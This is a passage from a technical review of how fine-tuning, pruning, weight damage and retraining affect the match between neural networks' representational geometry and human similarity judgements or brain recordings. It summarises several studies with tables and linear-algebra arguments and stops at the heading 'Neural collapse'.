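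They compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions tuned to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images. The base model predicted people better in almost every pair. The average differences were 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for images, all below the 0.2 that conventionally counts as a small effect. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

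The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's biases and shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. But fine-tuning on people's responses can increase agreement. Centaur, a model trained this way, predicted people's responses better even in experiments that were not part of its training.

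This kind of score penalises overconfidence as well as wrong predictions. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose option A and the rest choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 scores 0.61. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 also ranks the more popular option first, but it scores 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 for guessing. Post-training might therefore lower agreement just by making models more certain. Binz and colleagues checked this using accuracy, which depends only on the option a model ranks first. Accuracy fell, so post-training must also have changed which options the models ranked first.

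A model's confidence can nevertheless change the result of a comparison. Hou (2026), in *HumanDec*, cites the Psych-201 finding and tests a related question in vision. Hou compared two vision-language models with "decision models", versions of them tuned to choose among a fixed set of options. The models predicted which of 16 categories people had chosen for degraded images, including people's mistakes. After Hou rescaled each model's confidence using a separate set of human responses, the decision models predicted people's choices on an independent set of photographs better than their base versions did in all six comparisons. Without the rescaling, one decision model did worse than its base version in all three of its comparisons.

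This advantage shrank or reversed in 16 of 18 comparisons after Hou fine-tuned both versions on human choices. One of the pairs is also not a clean before-and-after test, because its developer had averaged in weights from another model before the decision tuning.

These results do not show that the models' representations became more or less human-like, because a choice depends on both the representation and how later layers turn it into probabilities, and tuning can change either. In the Qwen2.5 family, instruction tuning raised the agreement of activations with human word similarity by more than ten points but slightly lowered agreement with choices in Psych-201. The two findings come from different tasks as well as different measures, so they do not directly compare representations with choices. They are still compatible, and lower agreement in choices is not by itself evidence that representational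 alignment fell.

### Brain recordings

Two further studies compared networks with brain activity instead of similarity judgements. *Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AV-HuBERT, a 12-layer network, before and after fine-tuning it to transcribe speech with street and playground noise in the background. Twenty people listened to 16 noisy clips, each about a minute long, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG).

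The researchers used regression to estimate the part of each person's response that followed a particular feature of the sound. They then used RSA to compare these estimated responses with each layer of the network. Fine-tuning had a different effect on each feature:

| Feature | Similarity rose | Similarity fell |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness of the speech | – | Layers 2–11 |
| Loudness of the noise | Layers 1–5 | Layers 6–9 |
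| Starts of words | Layers 2–8 | – |
| Unexpectedness of words | Layers 2–8 | – |

Luo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances brain alignment, but that is a generous reading because similarity fell for speech loudness in nearly every layer. More accurately, fine-tuning redistributed the similarity. For example, similarity to the noise response rose in layer 3 but fell in layer 7. The clips also came from the same collections as the fine-tuning data, so training may have included some of them.

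Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment Between Transformer-Based Models* that fine-tuning and instruction tuning barely changed their measure of brain alignment. They treated each attention head as a graph whose links show how strongly the head connects each position in an input to the others. They calculated these links from the model's weights and a code for each position, without using any text or images. They summarised each graph with five numbers, including measures of how tightly its nodes cluster and how short the paths between them are. They then compared these with the same five numbers for seven brain networks, derived from scans of 1,042 people at rest.

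Chen and colleagues infer from the small differences between base and fine-tuned models that pretraining largely determines this property. They may be right, but the measure is calculated without any input, so it cannot show how far apart a model's representations of a dog and a cat are. They also point out that two networks could have identical values on this measure and perform completely different computations. Its stability is therefore no reason to doubt the changes that other studies found with RSA.

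### Which directions of change are established

Adversarial fine-tuning has the clearest effect, raising agreement with human perceptual judgements. This increase appeared in several networks and two sets of judgements, and it has a plausible cause. It is not known whether the effect extends to conceptual judgements.

Fine-tuning on drawings improved the network's match with human judgements of drawings and sketches but reduced it for photographs. Fine-tuning on other kinds of image would probably also improve the match for the new kind and reduce it for the old, but the evidence comes from one network. The result does show that a network can keep its accuracy on photographs while its match with human judgements of them declines.

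For language models, instruction tuning usually maintains or improves agreement with human judgements of word similarity, with large gains only in some model families. Post-training tends to make models slightly worse at predicting people's choices in experiments. Both findings come from model versions that developers released, with no control for the extra training.

Fine-tuning is often used to adapt an image classifier to new photographs and labels. None of these studies measured conceptual alignment before and after that kind of training, so it is not known whether alignment usually rises or falls.

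## Damaging a network and retraining it

Fine-tuning usually trains a network on a new task. In a damage experiment, researchers remove or corrupt part of a trained network and then retrain it on its original task. They can then see whether relearning the task also restores the original representational geometry. Most of these studies aim to simulate brain disease, so they usually compare the network with its own undamaged state or with brain recordings rather than with people's similarity judgements.

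### Damage without retraining

Tuladhar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Neurodegeneration in silico With Deep Learning*, simulated posterior cortical atrophy, a form of Alzheimer's disease that affects the brain's visual areas. They trained 25 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes (such as roses) belong to 20 broader groups (such as flowers). They then set randomly chosen weights to zero, 0.1 per cent at a time, without retraining.

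Accuracy started at 76.5 per cent, fell measurably once 0.2 per cent of the weights were removed, and reached the chance level of 1 per cent at 30 per cent. At each stage, the team correlated the dissimilarity matrix of the layer before the output with the matrix from the same network before damage. This correlation also fell, but it was still above the noise level when accuracy had reached chance, so some of the original geometry remained after the networks could no longer name objects.

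However, even a very faint resemblance to the original geometry would exceed the noise level. The team estimated that level by scrambling the matrix, and it was almost exactly zero because 10,000 test images form about 50 million pairs.

A damaged network can lose accuracy but keep its geometry, because accuracy also depends on the boundaries in the output layer. In the one-unit example from the beginning, if damage cut every activation to a tenth of its value, the cat, the dog and the candelabra would all fall below the first boundary. The network would label all three as cats, but the relative distances between them would not change.

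The networks had never received the 20 group labels, but their representations reflected the groups. Damage also weakened this grouping more slowly than the distinctions between individual classes. Before damage, 39 per cent of mistakes stayed within the right group, such as labelling a rose a tulip, compared with 5 per cent for random guesses. That share held until 1.3 per cent of the weights had been removed, after which the mistakes became more random. Part of the advantage for groups may be statistical, because pooling five classes into each group averages out some of the noise that damage adds.

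### Accuracy and geometry after retraining

Moore, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of neuroplasticity in a CNN-based in-silico model of neurodegeneration*, added retraining to this design. They started with a version of VGG-19 that they had pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each round of damage set a random 20 per cent of the remaining weights to zero, so the share removed after *n* rounds was

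1 − 0.8ⁿ

which is 20 per cent after one round, 48.8 per cent after three and 96.5 per cent after fifteen. After every round, the team retrained the surviving weights on the original training images for three epochs, while the removed weights stayed at zero. They repeated the whole procedure ten times with different random removals.

The table shows the results of the first round. The second row gives the correlation between the network's dissimilarity matrix and the healthy network's, measured in the layer before the output.

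| Measure | Healthy | After damage | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.7 | 10.0 | 92.4 |
| Match with healthy geometry | 1 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Accuracy fell to the level of guessing among ten classes and then recovered almost completely. The share of the lost accuracy that returned was

(92.4 − 10.0) / (93.7 − 10.0) ≈ 0.98

while the geometry covered a smaller share of the distance back to a perfect match:

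(0.78 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.71

The size of this gap depends on the kind of correlation. Moore and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of matrix entries that have the same order in both networks minus the share that have opposite orders. A value of 0.78 therefore means that 89 per cent of the pairs have the same order. If the dissimilarities in the two matrices followed a joint normal distribution, τ values of 0.25 and 0.78 would correspond to ordinary correlations of 0.38 and 0.94. By that measure, retraining would have covered 90 per cent of the distance instead of 71. The recovery is incomplete on both measures, but the two percentages are not directly comparable.

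Heavier damage provides stronger evidence that accuracy can return without the original geometry. In later rounds, each removal again cut accuracy to about 10 per cent, and retraining raised it to 87.4 per cent with 83.2 per cent of the weights gone, and to 77.6 per cent with 96.5 per cent gone. Once more than 95 per cent of the weights were gone, retraining still restored about four fifths of the lost accuracy, but it did not measurably improve the match between the network's geometry and the healthy matrix. This finding does not depend on which correlation scale is used.

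The team ran the same experiment on a compressed network to check whether the recovery relied on spare capacity. They had compressed it by removing whole filters with small weights, which left 8.54 per cent of the original weights and an accuracy of 93.3 per cent. After the first round of damage, the match between this network's geometry and its geometry before the damage was 0.22. Retraining raised it to 0.76, much as in the full network.

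With about 0.7 million weights left in each, the compressed network recovered to 88.1 per cent and the full one to 77.6 per cent, so the number of surviving weights did not by itself determine how well a network recovered. However, the two networks had reached that size in different ways. The compressed network had lost most of its weights through careful selection and then gone through four rounds of random damage, while the full network had gone through fifteen rounds.

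Moore and colleagues did not run the control described earlier, in which an undamaged copy gets the same extra training. Some of the shortfall in the geometry could therefore be drift that three more epochs would cause in any network. It is also unclear how closely two undamaged networks from separate training runs would match. If they typically correlated at 0.8, a retrained network that correlated with the original at 0.78 would differ from it about as much as a separately trained, undamaged network would.

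The network uses batch normalisation, so outdated stored averages may also have contributed to the collapse in accuracy. Retraining updates these averages, which may have contributed to the rebound. Recalculating them without changing any weights would show how much they contributed, but Moore and colleagues do not describe such a test.

### Brain prediction can recover when accuracy does not

Moore and colleagues found the opposite result when they measured brain alignment in the same experiment. They calculated a Brain-Score for each network by fitting regressions that predict recordings from four visual areas in macaques, then averaging the results. The healthy full network scored 0.342 and the healthy compressed network scored 0.343.

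| Weights removed | Full, damaged | Full, retrained | Compressed, damaged | Compressed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.335 | 0.341 | 0.291 | 0.348 |
| 48.8% | 0.329 | 0.345 | 0.290 | 0.342 |
| 79.0% | 0.309 | 0.341 | 0.279 | 0.346 |
| 94.5% | 0.244 | 0.338 | 0.267 | 0.320 |
| 96.5% | 0.278 | 0.342 | 0.266 | 0.300 |

With 96.5 per cent of its weights removed, the retrained full network returned to exactly 0.342, but its accuracy reached only 77.6 per cent. Moore and colleagues conclude that retraining lets a network keep brain-like features even though it still has trouble recognising objects.

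The score's return is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems, because the score had barely fallen. After the first round of damage, the full network performed at chance, but its score was still 0.335, 98 per cent of its healthy value. The reported standard deviations are mostly between 0.02 and 0.03, larger than many of the differences in the table.

A fitted measure like this one can disagree with the dissimilarity matrix because, as with a linear probe, it is refitted to each version of the network. If damage and retraining halve one unit's activations, the regression can double that unit's weight and make the same prediction as before, while the distances in the matrix change.

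A fitted measure can also disagree with accuracy because the regression needs only the visual information that the recorded neurons respond to. Neurons in V1, for instance, respond largely to edges, so a network may represent edges well enough to predict those neurons' responses and still confuse cats with dogs.

Compressing a language model can also reduce its competence while leaving its prediction of brain activity largely unchanged. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, pruned several models by removing the smallest 10, 25 or 50 per cent of their weights, without retraining them. They also tested quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. They then fitted regressions from the models' activations to brain scans of nine people listening to stories. Brain prediction was stable up to a threshold between 10 and 25 per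 cent pruning, then fell sharply, especially in small models. Most forms of quantisation also left it largely unchanged. However, compression made it harder for simple classifiers to extract syntax, word forms and the structure of a text from the activations.

Fitted measures can still detect a loss if researchers track where in the network they measure. Shah, Tran and Yamins (2024), in *Modeling Localized Synaptic Degeneration and Neural Plasticity in Visual Cortex*, used CORnet-S, a network with separate blocks that represent the areas V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. They damaged one block at a time, repeatedly removing 20 per cent of its weights and retraining the surviving weights on ImageNet photographs. Even with about 99.85 per cent of a block's weights gone, the network regained much of its accuracy. It needed only about 1/128 of the training images to recover from damage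 in V1 or V2, and about 1/32 for damage in the later blocks.

Damaging the V1 block reduced its ability to predict recordings from the real V1, and this ability never recovered. The V2 block kept its ability to predict those recordings, and at about 99 per cent damage it predicted them better than the V1 block did. The V2 block's filters also began to respond to simpler, more edge-like patterns. Part of the V1 block's function seems to have moved to the V2 block. If the researchers had scored only whichever block predicted V1 best, they would have missed most of this change.

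These results need not contradict those of Moore and colleagues, who damaged the whole network at once and averaged the scores for four brain areas. The two studies also used different architectures and training images, so the location of the damage is only one possible reason for the difference.

### The missing comparison with human judgements

None of these three studies of damaged vision networks compared the networks with human similarity judgements. How closely a retrained network matches the healthy one is a poor substitute, because the healthy network only partly matches human judgements. A retrained network that has moved away from its original geometry could have moved towards human judgements or away from them.

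The room for change is large even when the match looks good. Suppose the healthy network's dissimilarities correlate with people's at *a*, and with the retrained network's at *b*. The correlation between the retrained network and people can then lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

In the comparison by Takahashi and colleagues, networks trained on labelled photographs correlated with the THINGS judgements at about 0.4. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.94, the converted value from the first round of damage, the damaged network's correlation with the judgements could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.69. The extremes are unlikely, but the healthy network's matrix does not rule out a substantial loss or gain.

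In *Towards realistic simulation of disease progression in the visual cortex with CNNs*, Moore, Kang and colleagues (2025) develop a convolutional network that simulates diseases of the visual system, aiming for more biological realism than earlier work. *Degradation and plasticity in convolutional neural networks* describes a related model, a highly compressed network whose weights decay progressively, with retraining between rounds. The paper tracks accuracy and the representations in each layer, which could show whether recovery in one layer hides a loss in another.

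A direct test would present the same odd-one-out triplets to the original, damaged and retrained versions of a network, alongside the controls described earlier. Pruning studies have used some parts of this test, but not all of them together.

### Pruning and distorted images

Engineers usually prune a network to reduce the computation it needs, removing the weights that seem to matter least. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) tested whether pruning also makes networks more human-like. They trained two ResNets and two vision transformers on ImageNet, removed the smallest 20 per cent of each network's weights, retrained it on the full original schedule, and repeated these steps until almost no weights were left.

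Human alignment here means accuracy on 17 sets of distorted images, such as silhouettes, pictures with false colours and photographs with added noise. People recognise these images almost perfectly, while networks often fail because they rely on texture more than shape. The test therefore measures whether a network recognises distorted images as well as people do, not whether it treats the same things as similar.

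Accuracy on the distorted images generally fell as pruning went on, though less in the smaller networks than in the larger ones. Cassano and colleagues call the exceptions sweet spots. The smallest ResNet, with 18 layers, improved on silhouettes at pruning steps 1, 8, 10, 12 and 14, on one set of colour images at step 3 and on false colours at step 4. The paper reports these gains by step, not by the share of weights removed. The percentages it gives for other tests, such as 15 and 25.8 per cent, do not fit steps of 20 per cent, so calculating that share from the step number would be unreliable.

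The scattered gains on silhouettes seem more likely to be chance than evidence that a particular level of pruning suits human perception. Four networks, 17 data sets and at least 14 steps give more than 900 opportunities for a score to rise, and the paper does not report repeated runs that would show how much scores vary.

One example shows how a network's mistakes can change as pruning proceeds. Before any pruning, the 50-layer ResNet mislabelled a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, as a sturgeon. As pruning removed more weights, the label changed to chameleon and then to Komodo dragon. Cassano and colleagues attribute this to the scaly texture the animals share. "Komodo dragon" is further in meaning from "tench" than "sturgeon" is, but all three mistakes lower accuracy equally.

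### Pruning guided by human judgements

Researchers can also choose which parts of a network to remove based on how the removal affects its agreement with people. Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*, using the six sets of 120 photographs that Peterson and colleagues had collected. They pruned the 4,096-unit layer just before the output of VGG-19 and did not retrain the network.

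The procedure first removes each unit *k* on its own and calculates how much the match with human ratings changes:

Dₖ = R²(all units) − R²(all units except k)

R² is the share of the variance in the human ratings that the network's similarities explain. A positive Dₖ means the unit helps. The procedure then starts with no units, adds them one at a time from the most to the least helpful, and keeps the set that gives the highest R². The team selected the units using 96 of the photographs and tested them on the other 24, rotating the groups so that each photograph was in the test group once. The table gives the average R² on the test photographs. The reweighted column gives the results of the same test for Peterson and colleagues' method, which fits one weight per unit.

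| Image set | All units | Reweighted | Pruned | Units kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 807 |
| Mixed | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 830 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 647 |
| Vegetables | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 605 |
| Fruits | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 563 |
| Furniture | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 557 |

Pruning improved the match for every set. For animals, it raised the explained variance from 0.61 to 0.75 while keeping about 20 per cent of the units. It also did better than reweighting in all six sets, although reweighting can in principle do everything pruning does by setting some weights to zero. This is probably because 96 photographs are too few to fit 4,096 weights reliably, while only choosing whether to keep or drop each unit leaves less room for overfitting.

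Tarigopula and colleagues instead propose that the useful units already have the right strength and the irrelevant ones merely dilute them. In support, they found that reweighting the pruned units made predictions worse in every set. Reweighting the same number of randomly selected units improved predictions for animals, so the small number of units alone does not explain the failure. But overfitting could still contribute, since the procedure had already tuned the pruned set to the same 96 photographs.

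The pruning that improved the match also made the network less accurate. When the pruned layer fed into the original output layer, the network's top label was right for 56 to 66 per cent of ImageNet photographs, depending on the image set used to guide the pruning, compared with 74.5 per cent before pruning. The mistakes also shifted towards the category used for pruning. When the network pruned for animals failed badly on a picture of something else, it labelled the picture an animal 30 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent.

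The network's match with human judgements improved while its accuracy fell. It's not known whether the improvement would last if retraining the whole network then restored its accuracy.

The method also works on an earlier layer. *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (Truong, Pesenti and Hasson, 2024) scored the 512 feature maps in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 in the same way. The higher-scoring maps predicted new human judgements better than the full set did. This test was easier than Tarigopula and colleagues' because it held out pairs of photographs rather than individual photographs.

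A network pruned for one kind of object may not suit another. *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models* (Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson, 2025) compared the units that the procedure kept for animals, vehicles, fruits, furniture and vegetables. Only one of the 4,096 units appeared in all five sets, and about 1,500 appeared in none. Random sets of the same sizes would give similar numbers, with fewer than one unit in all five sets on average and about 1,600 in none.

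The selection improves predictions for new photographs, so it cannot be random. The overlap suggests that the units that matter for one category are mostly unrelated to those that matter for another. Fruits and vegetables are the exception, with an overlap about twice what chance would give. Losing particular units could therefore worsen a network's match with judgements of furniture but not of animals, and an average over all objects might not reveal this.

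### Relearning in a model of semantic dementia

Retraining can also determine which distinctions a damaged network keeps. People with semantic dementia gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. They tend to confuse similar things first and make broader mistakes later, and they often call an unusual member of a category by the name of a more typical one. *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (Jarvis, Klar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether damage alone could produce this pattern in a simple network or whether the network also had to relearn.

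The network learned to list the features of objects in a hierarchy, in which closely related objects share more features. It had one hidden layer and was linear, meaning it only multiplied and added. After training, the team deleted hidden neurons one at a time, and in some runs retrained the network for 200 epochs after each deletion. They also tested a version whose hidden neurons set negative values to zero (ReLU). The table shows the errors on broad and fine distinctions, as percentages of a naive model's error.

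| Hidden neurons | Relearning | Broad distinctions | Fine distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 58.3 | 79.9 |
| Linear | 200 epochs | 0.0 | 62.5 |
| ReLU | None | 51.5 | 84.5 |
| ReLU | 200 epochs | 2.8 | 62.5 |

The networks lost information at every level without relearning, but when they relearned, they kept the broad distinctions almost perfectly and lost mainly the fine ones. When some objects appeared twice as often during relearning, the network also began to assign the features of frequent objects to rarer ones, much as patients do.

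The linear network shows why. With *k* hidden neurons left, it can represent at most *k* independent patterns of features. Relearning reduces the total error, so it tends to preserve the patterns that account for most of the features, which in a hierarchy are the broad ones. For example, if the objects are a canary, a robin, an oak and a pine, and only two neurons remain, the error is lowest when one pattern represents what all four share and the other represents the difference between animals and plants. The canary and the robin then get identical features. Without relearning, each deletion removes whatever mixture of broad and fine information the neuron carried.

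Jarvis and colleagues conclude that relearning is necessary for this order of loss in networks with a linear output. Their figures suggest instead that relearning strengthens this order but is not necessary for it, since the broad errors were smaller than the fine ones even without relearning. Tuladhar and colleagues also found that broad groups outlasted individual classes in a much larger network that never relearned.

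If larger networks behave the same way, tests on varied sets such as THINGS could miss much of the damage, because scores on those sets depend mainly on broad divisions. Triplets drawn from a single category would be more likely to reveal it.

### A language-model circuit that re-formed

Retraining does sometimes restore the original mechanism. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) examines how GPT-2-small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a book to". The right answer is the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had identified the circuit, or group of heads, that does this. Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

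The team corrupted the model by fine-tuning it on sentences with wrong endings. In one version, the sentences ended with the repeated name, as in Anna giving the book to Anna. In another, they ended with a random name that had not appeared in the sentence. The team measured performance as the score for the right name minus the score for the repeated one. After five epochs on the first version, this difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model strongly preferred the repeated name.

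To find out what had changed, Chhabra and colleagues replaced the activations of individual heads and observed the effect on the output. Most of the change was in the circuit's own heads. The name movers, for instance, now promoted the repeated name and suppressed the correct one. When the team fine-tuned the corrupted model on correct sentences, performance recovered and the same heads resumed their old functions, with a stronger effect on the output than in the original model. The mechanism for a second task, in which the model must produce a number greater than the one given earlier in the sentence, also returned after corruption and retraining.

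The study also fine-tuned the uncorrupted model on the correct sentences, which comes close to the control that the vision studies lack. After three epochs, the difference between the two names' scores rose from 3.55 to 11.56, and the original heads became stronger in this model too. The extra strength after recovery therefore probably comes from training on correct sentences rather than from recovering from corruption.

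The evidence covers one small model and two narrow tasks, and concerns what particular attention heads do. Chhabra and colleagues did not compare distances between representations or use human judgements, so the geometry of those representations could have changed even though the circuit returned.

The kind of damage may explain why this mechanism recovered but the geometry in Moore and colleagues' heavily damaged networks did not. Corrupting GPT-2-small changed its weights without removing any, and most of the model outside the circuit seems to have changed little. Retraining could therefore move the affected heads back towards their old functions. Moore and colleagues held the removed weights at zero, so their networks had to relearn the task with the remaining connections.

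## Why performance can return without the original representation

Retraining adjusts a network's weights to reduce the error in its outputs. That error doesn't depend directly on the distances between representations in an earlier layer, so those distances can change as long as later layers compensate. A network can therefore regain its accuracy without regaining its old geometry. Whether the old geometry returns also depends on the starting weights, which similarities the training targets contain, and whether anything besides the error favours one solution over another.

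### Equal outputs from different distances

The simplest case is a network with two layers of weights and no activation function. For an input *x* it computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x

where W₁x is the hidden representation. Now multiply the first layer by any invertible matrix *A* and the second by its inverse. The output becomes

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

which is the same as before for every possible input. But the distance between two hidden representations changes from ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ to ‖A(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖.

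Suppose the hidden layer represents a cat as (2, 0), a dog as (2, 1) and a car as (0, 0). Let *A* divide the first coordinate by four, and let the next layer multiply it by four.

| Pair | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, car | 2 | 0.5 |
| Dog, car | 2.24 | 1.12 |

Before the change, the cat and dog are closest, so the car is the odd one out, as most people would say. Afterwards, the cat and car are closest, so the dog is the odd one out. No accuracy test could detect this difference, because every output is the same.

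A linear probe could undo the change, so only the zero-shot score would have to fall.

Activation functions restrict this freedom but don't remove it. If a unit sets negative values to zero (ReLU), multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. But matrices that mix several units generally do change the output of a ReLU network.

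Networks with the same output can also differ in ways that no single matrix describes. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw one image by mapping pixel positions to colours. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and others learned the same images by gradient descent. Pictures of each unit's activations showed that the evolved networks tended to keep each regularity of the image in one place, while the trained ones split it into pieces and mixed the pieces with unrelated ones. These are toy networks, and the comparison did not involve similarity judgements.

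It is harder to say how far an ordinary trained network's weights can change without changing its outputs. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) looked for large regions of weight settings that give the same outputs on a chosen set of images. In one small ReLU network, they could typically move the weights about 300 times further along directions in such a region than along ordinary directions before the outputs changed noticeably.

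However, much of this freedom to change the weights without changing the output has no effect on the geometry. In the second hidden layer of their main network, at least three quarters of the directions with no effect on the output came from units that are inactive for some images. When such a unit's total input is negative, changing that input slightly leaves its activation at zero. A large set of equivalent weights is therefore not evidence of an equally large set of geometries.

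### Solutions that fix the geometry

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derive every set of weights that minimises the training error of a two-layer linear network with a wide enough hidden layer. They distinguish four families of solutions.

| Family | What it minimises besides the error | Distances between representations | Best under |
|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost free | – |
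| Least-squares | Size of the combined map W₂W₁ | Almost free | Input noise |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activations and output weights | Fixed by the data | Weight noise |
| Minimum weight-norm | Both sets of weights | Fixed by the data | Input noise |

Braun and colleagues showed how free the geometry can be using a task with 16 items in a hierarchy. The network had to list the groups each item belongs to, such as animals or birds. They could arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without adding any error. They call such representations task-agnostic because the distances between them depend on the choice of weights. In the two minimum-norm families, which they call task-specific, the representations can only rotate or reflect, so the distances are unique. With minimum representation-norm, the distances follow the hierarchy in the target outputs.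 With minimum weight-norm, they also reflect similarities among the inputs.

One of their simulations resembles repeated damage and retraining. They added a little random noise to both layers of a small network (standard deviation about 0.03 per step), used gradient descent to bring the error back down, and repeated this 100 times. For least-squares solutions, they also applied a correction that kept the network within the family. The RSA correlations between such networks fluctuated unpredictably, even when the networks computed the same function. The correlations stayed constant in the task-specific families, but there the researchers calculated each new set of weights from a formula. The constant correlations follow from how they defined the families, and do not show that retraining would keep a network inside them.

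Fitted comparisons were also an unreliable guide to function. When the team used regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's, success depended mainly on which families the networks belonged to, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

Noise in the inputs cannot settle which geometry a network uses, because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every choice of *A*. The same goes for errors on new data. Noise in the weights is different. An error in W₂ has more effect when the hidden activations are large, and an error in W₁ has more effect when the weights in W₂ are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected increase in the loss is, apart from a constant, proportional to

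‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where *X* contains all the inputs and each term is a sum of squares. Shrinking the activations reduces the first term, but the compensating increase in the output weights raises the second. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions make the sum as small as possible.

In the example, suppose the next layer originally passes on each coordinate with a weight of 1. The sum is then 9 + 2 = 11. After the change, the sum is 1.5 + 17 = 18.5, so the network that groups the cat with the car is more sensitive to noise. The lowest possible sum is about 7.2. At that minimum, the cat is 1.18 from the dog and 1.29 from the car, and the dog is 1.39 from the car. The car is the odd one out again because the cat and dog are the closest pair.

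Braun and colleagues also tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. They changed the hidden activations for 1,024 training images until the activations together formed a picture of two elephants, and the network still gave every training image the same label. They then altered networks without changing their outputs, by rescaling units, duplicating them or adding units whose activations the network didn't use. All three changes made the test error rise faster as noise in the weights increased, though duplication had the smallest effect because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. With almost no noise, the altered networks did as well as the originals.

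In the simulations, the representations in nonlinear networks could also change without affecting performance, with the same drawback as in linear networks. But the researchers constructed the altered networks deliberately, so it is unclear how often ordinary retraining would produce similar ones.

Task-specific also doesn't mean human-like. If the inputs are linearly independent, the formula for the minimum representation-norm family makes the matrix of hidden similarities equal to

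(YᵀY)^½

where *Y* contains the target outputs. This is the matrix square root of the similarities among the targets. In the hierarchy task, the targets for two birds have many entries in common. An ordinary classification target has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other, so no two classes have more in common than any other two. The formula then puts all the images of a class at one point and all the classes at equal distances. Robustness to weight noise would therefore favour human-like distances only if the targets contained human-like similarities.

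### Where retraining ends

The existence of many solutions does not determine which one retraining will reach. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain why the starting weights can matter. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the difference

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ

stays constant throughout the training of a linear network. For a single hidden unit, this is the square of the outgoing weight minus the square of the incoming one.

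If both weights of the first coordinate in the example start at 1 and damage cuts the incoming weight to 0.25, the difference of squares becomes 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375. If retraining changes only these two weights, it stops when their product is 1 again, with the incoming weight at about 0.80 and the outgoing weight at about 1.25. The output has then recovered completely, but the first coordinate is only about 80 per cent of its original size. The cat is now 1.6 from the car and still 1 from the dog, so the odd one out matches the human choice again, although the original distances have not returned. If the weights had instead become 0.25 and 4, the error would already be zero, and retraining would change nothing.

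In *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024), the difference takes the simple form λ*I*, which means that one layer outweighs the other evenly. The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the task depends on some distinction with strength *s*, the squared size of that distinction in the hidden layer after training is

√(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2

Suppose a broad distinction has strength 4 and a fine one has strength 1. When the layers are balanced (λ = 0), their squared sizes in the hidden layer are 4 and 1. When the output layer is larger (λ = 6), they are 2 and 0.16, so the broad distinction dominates even more. When the first layer is larger (λ = −6), they are 8 and 6.2, so the broad distinction is only slightly larger than the fine one.

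This suggests that weakening a later layer could leave an earlier layer too large relative to it, and so distort the earlier layer's geometry after retraining. None of the experiments on damaged networks described so far tests this. Real damage would rarely produce such a uniform imbalance, and Dominé and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold unchanged in non-linear networks.

Ordinary training takes larger steps and estimates the error from random batches of data. This is called stochastic gradient descent. Ziyin and Chuang approximate its effect as minimising

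average loss + η × average squared gradient

where η is the step size. In a two-layer network, the extra term penalises large activations and large output weights, much as weight noise does. They prove that for a class of deep linear networks it selects a single geometry, up to rotation and overall scale, although most solutions with the same error have a different one. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory*, an earlier paper from 2025, reports an experiment in which two deep linear networks learned from differently transformed images of digits. Every layer of one ended up aligned with every layer of the other.

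If this carried over to ordinary networks, the randomness of training would slowly restore a lost geometry even after the error had stopped falling. This is uncertain because the proof concerns where training ends, not how long it takes, and assumes that the remaining errors are unrelated to the inputs. Ziyin and Chuang also note that real models score only about 0.2 on a scale where identical geometries score 1.

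Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, can stop networks trained on differently transformed inputs from learning matching representations. This should matter less when a damaged network is retrained on its original data. In a two-layer linear network, the minimum weight-norm solution has a unique geometry for a given data set, so retraining with the same weight decay should eventually restore that geometry.

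### Neural collapse

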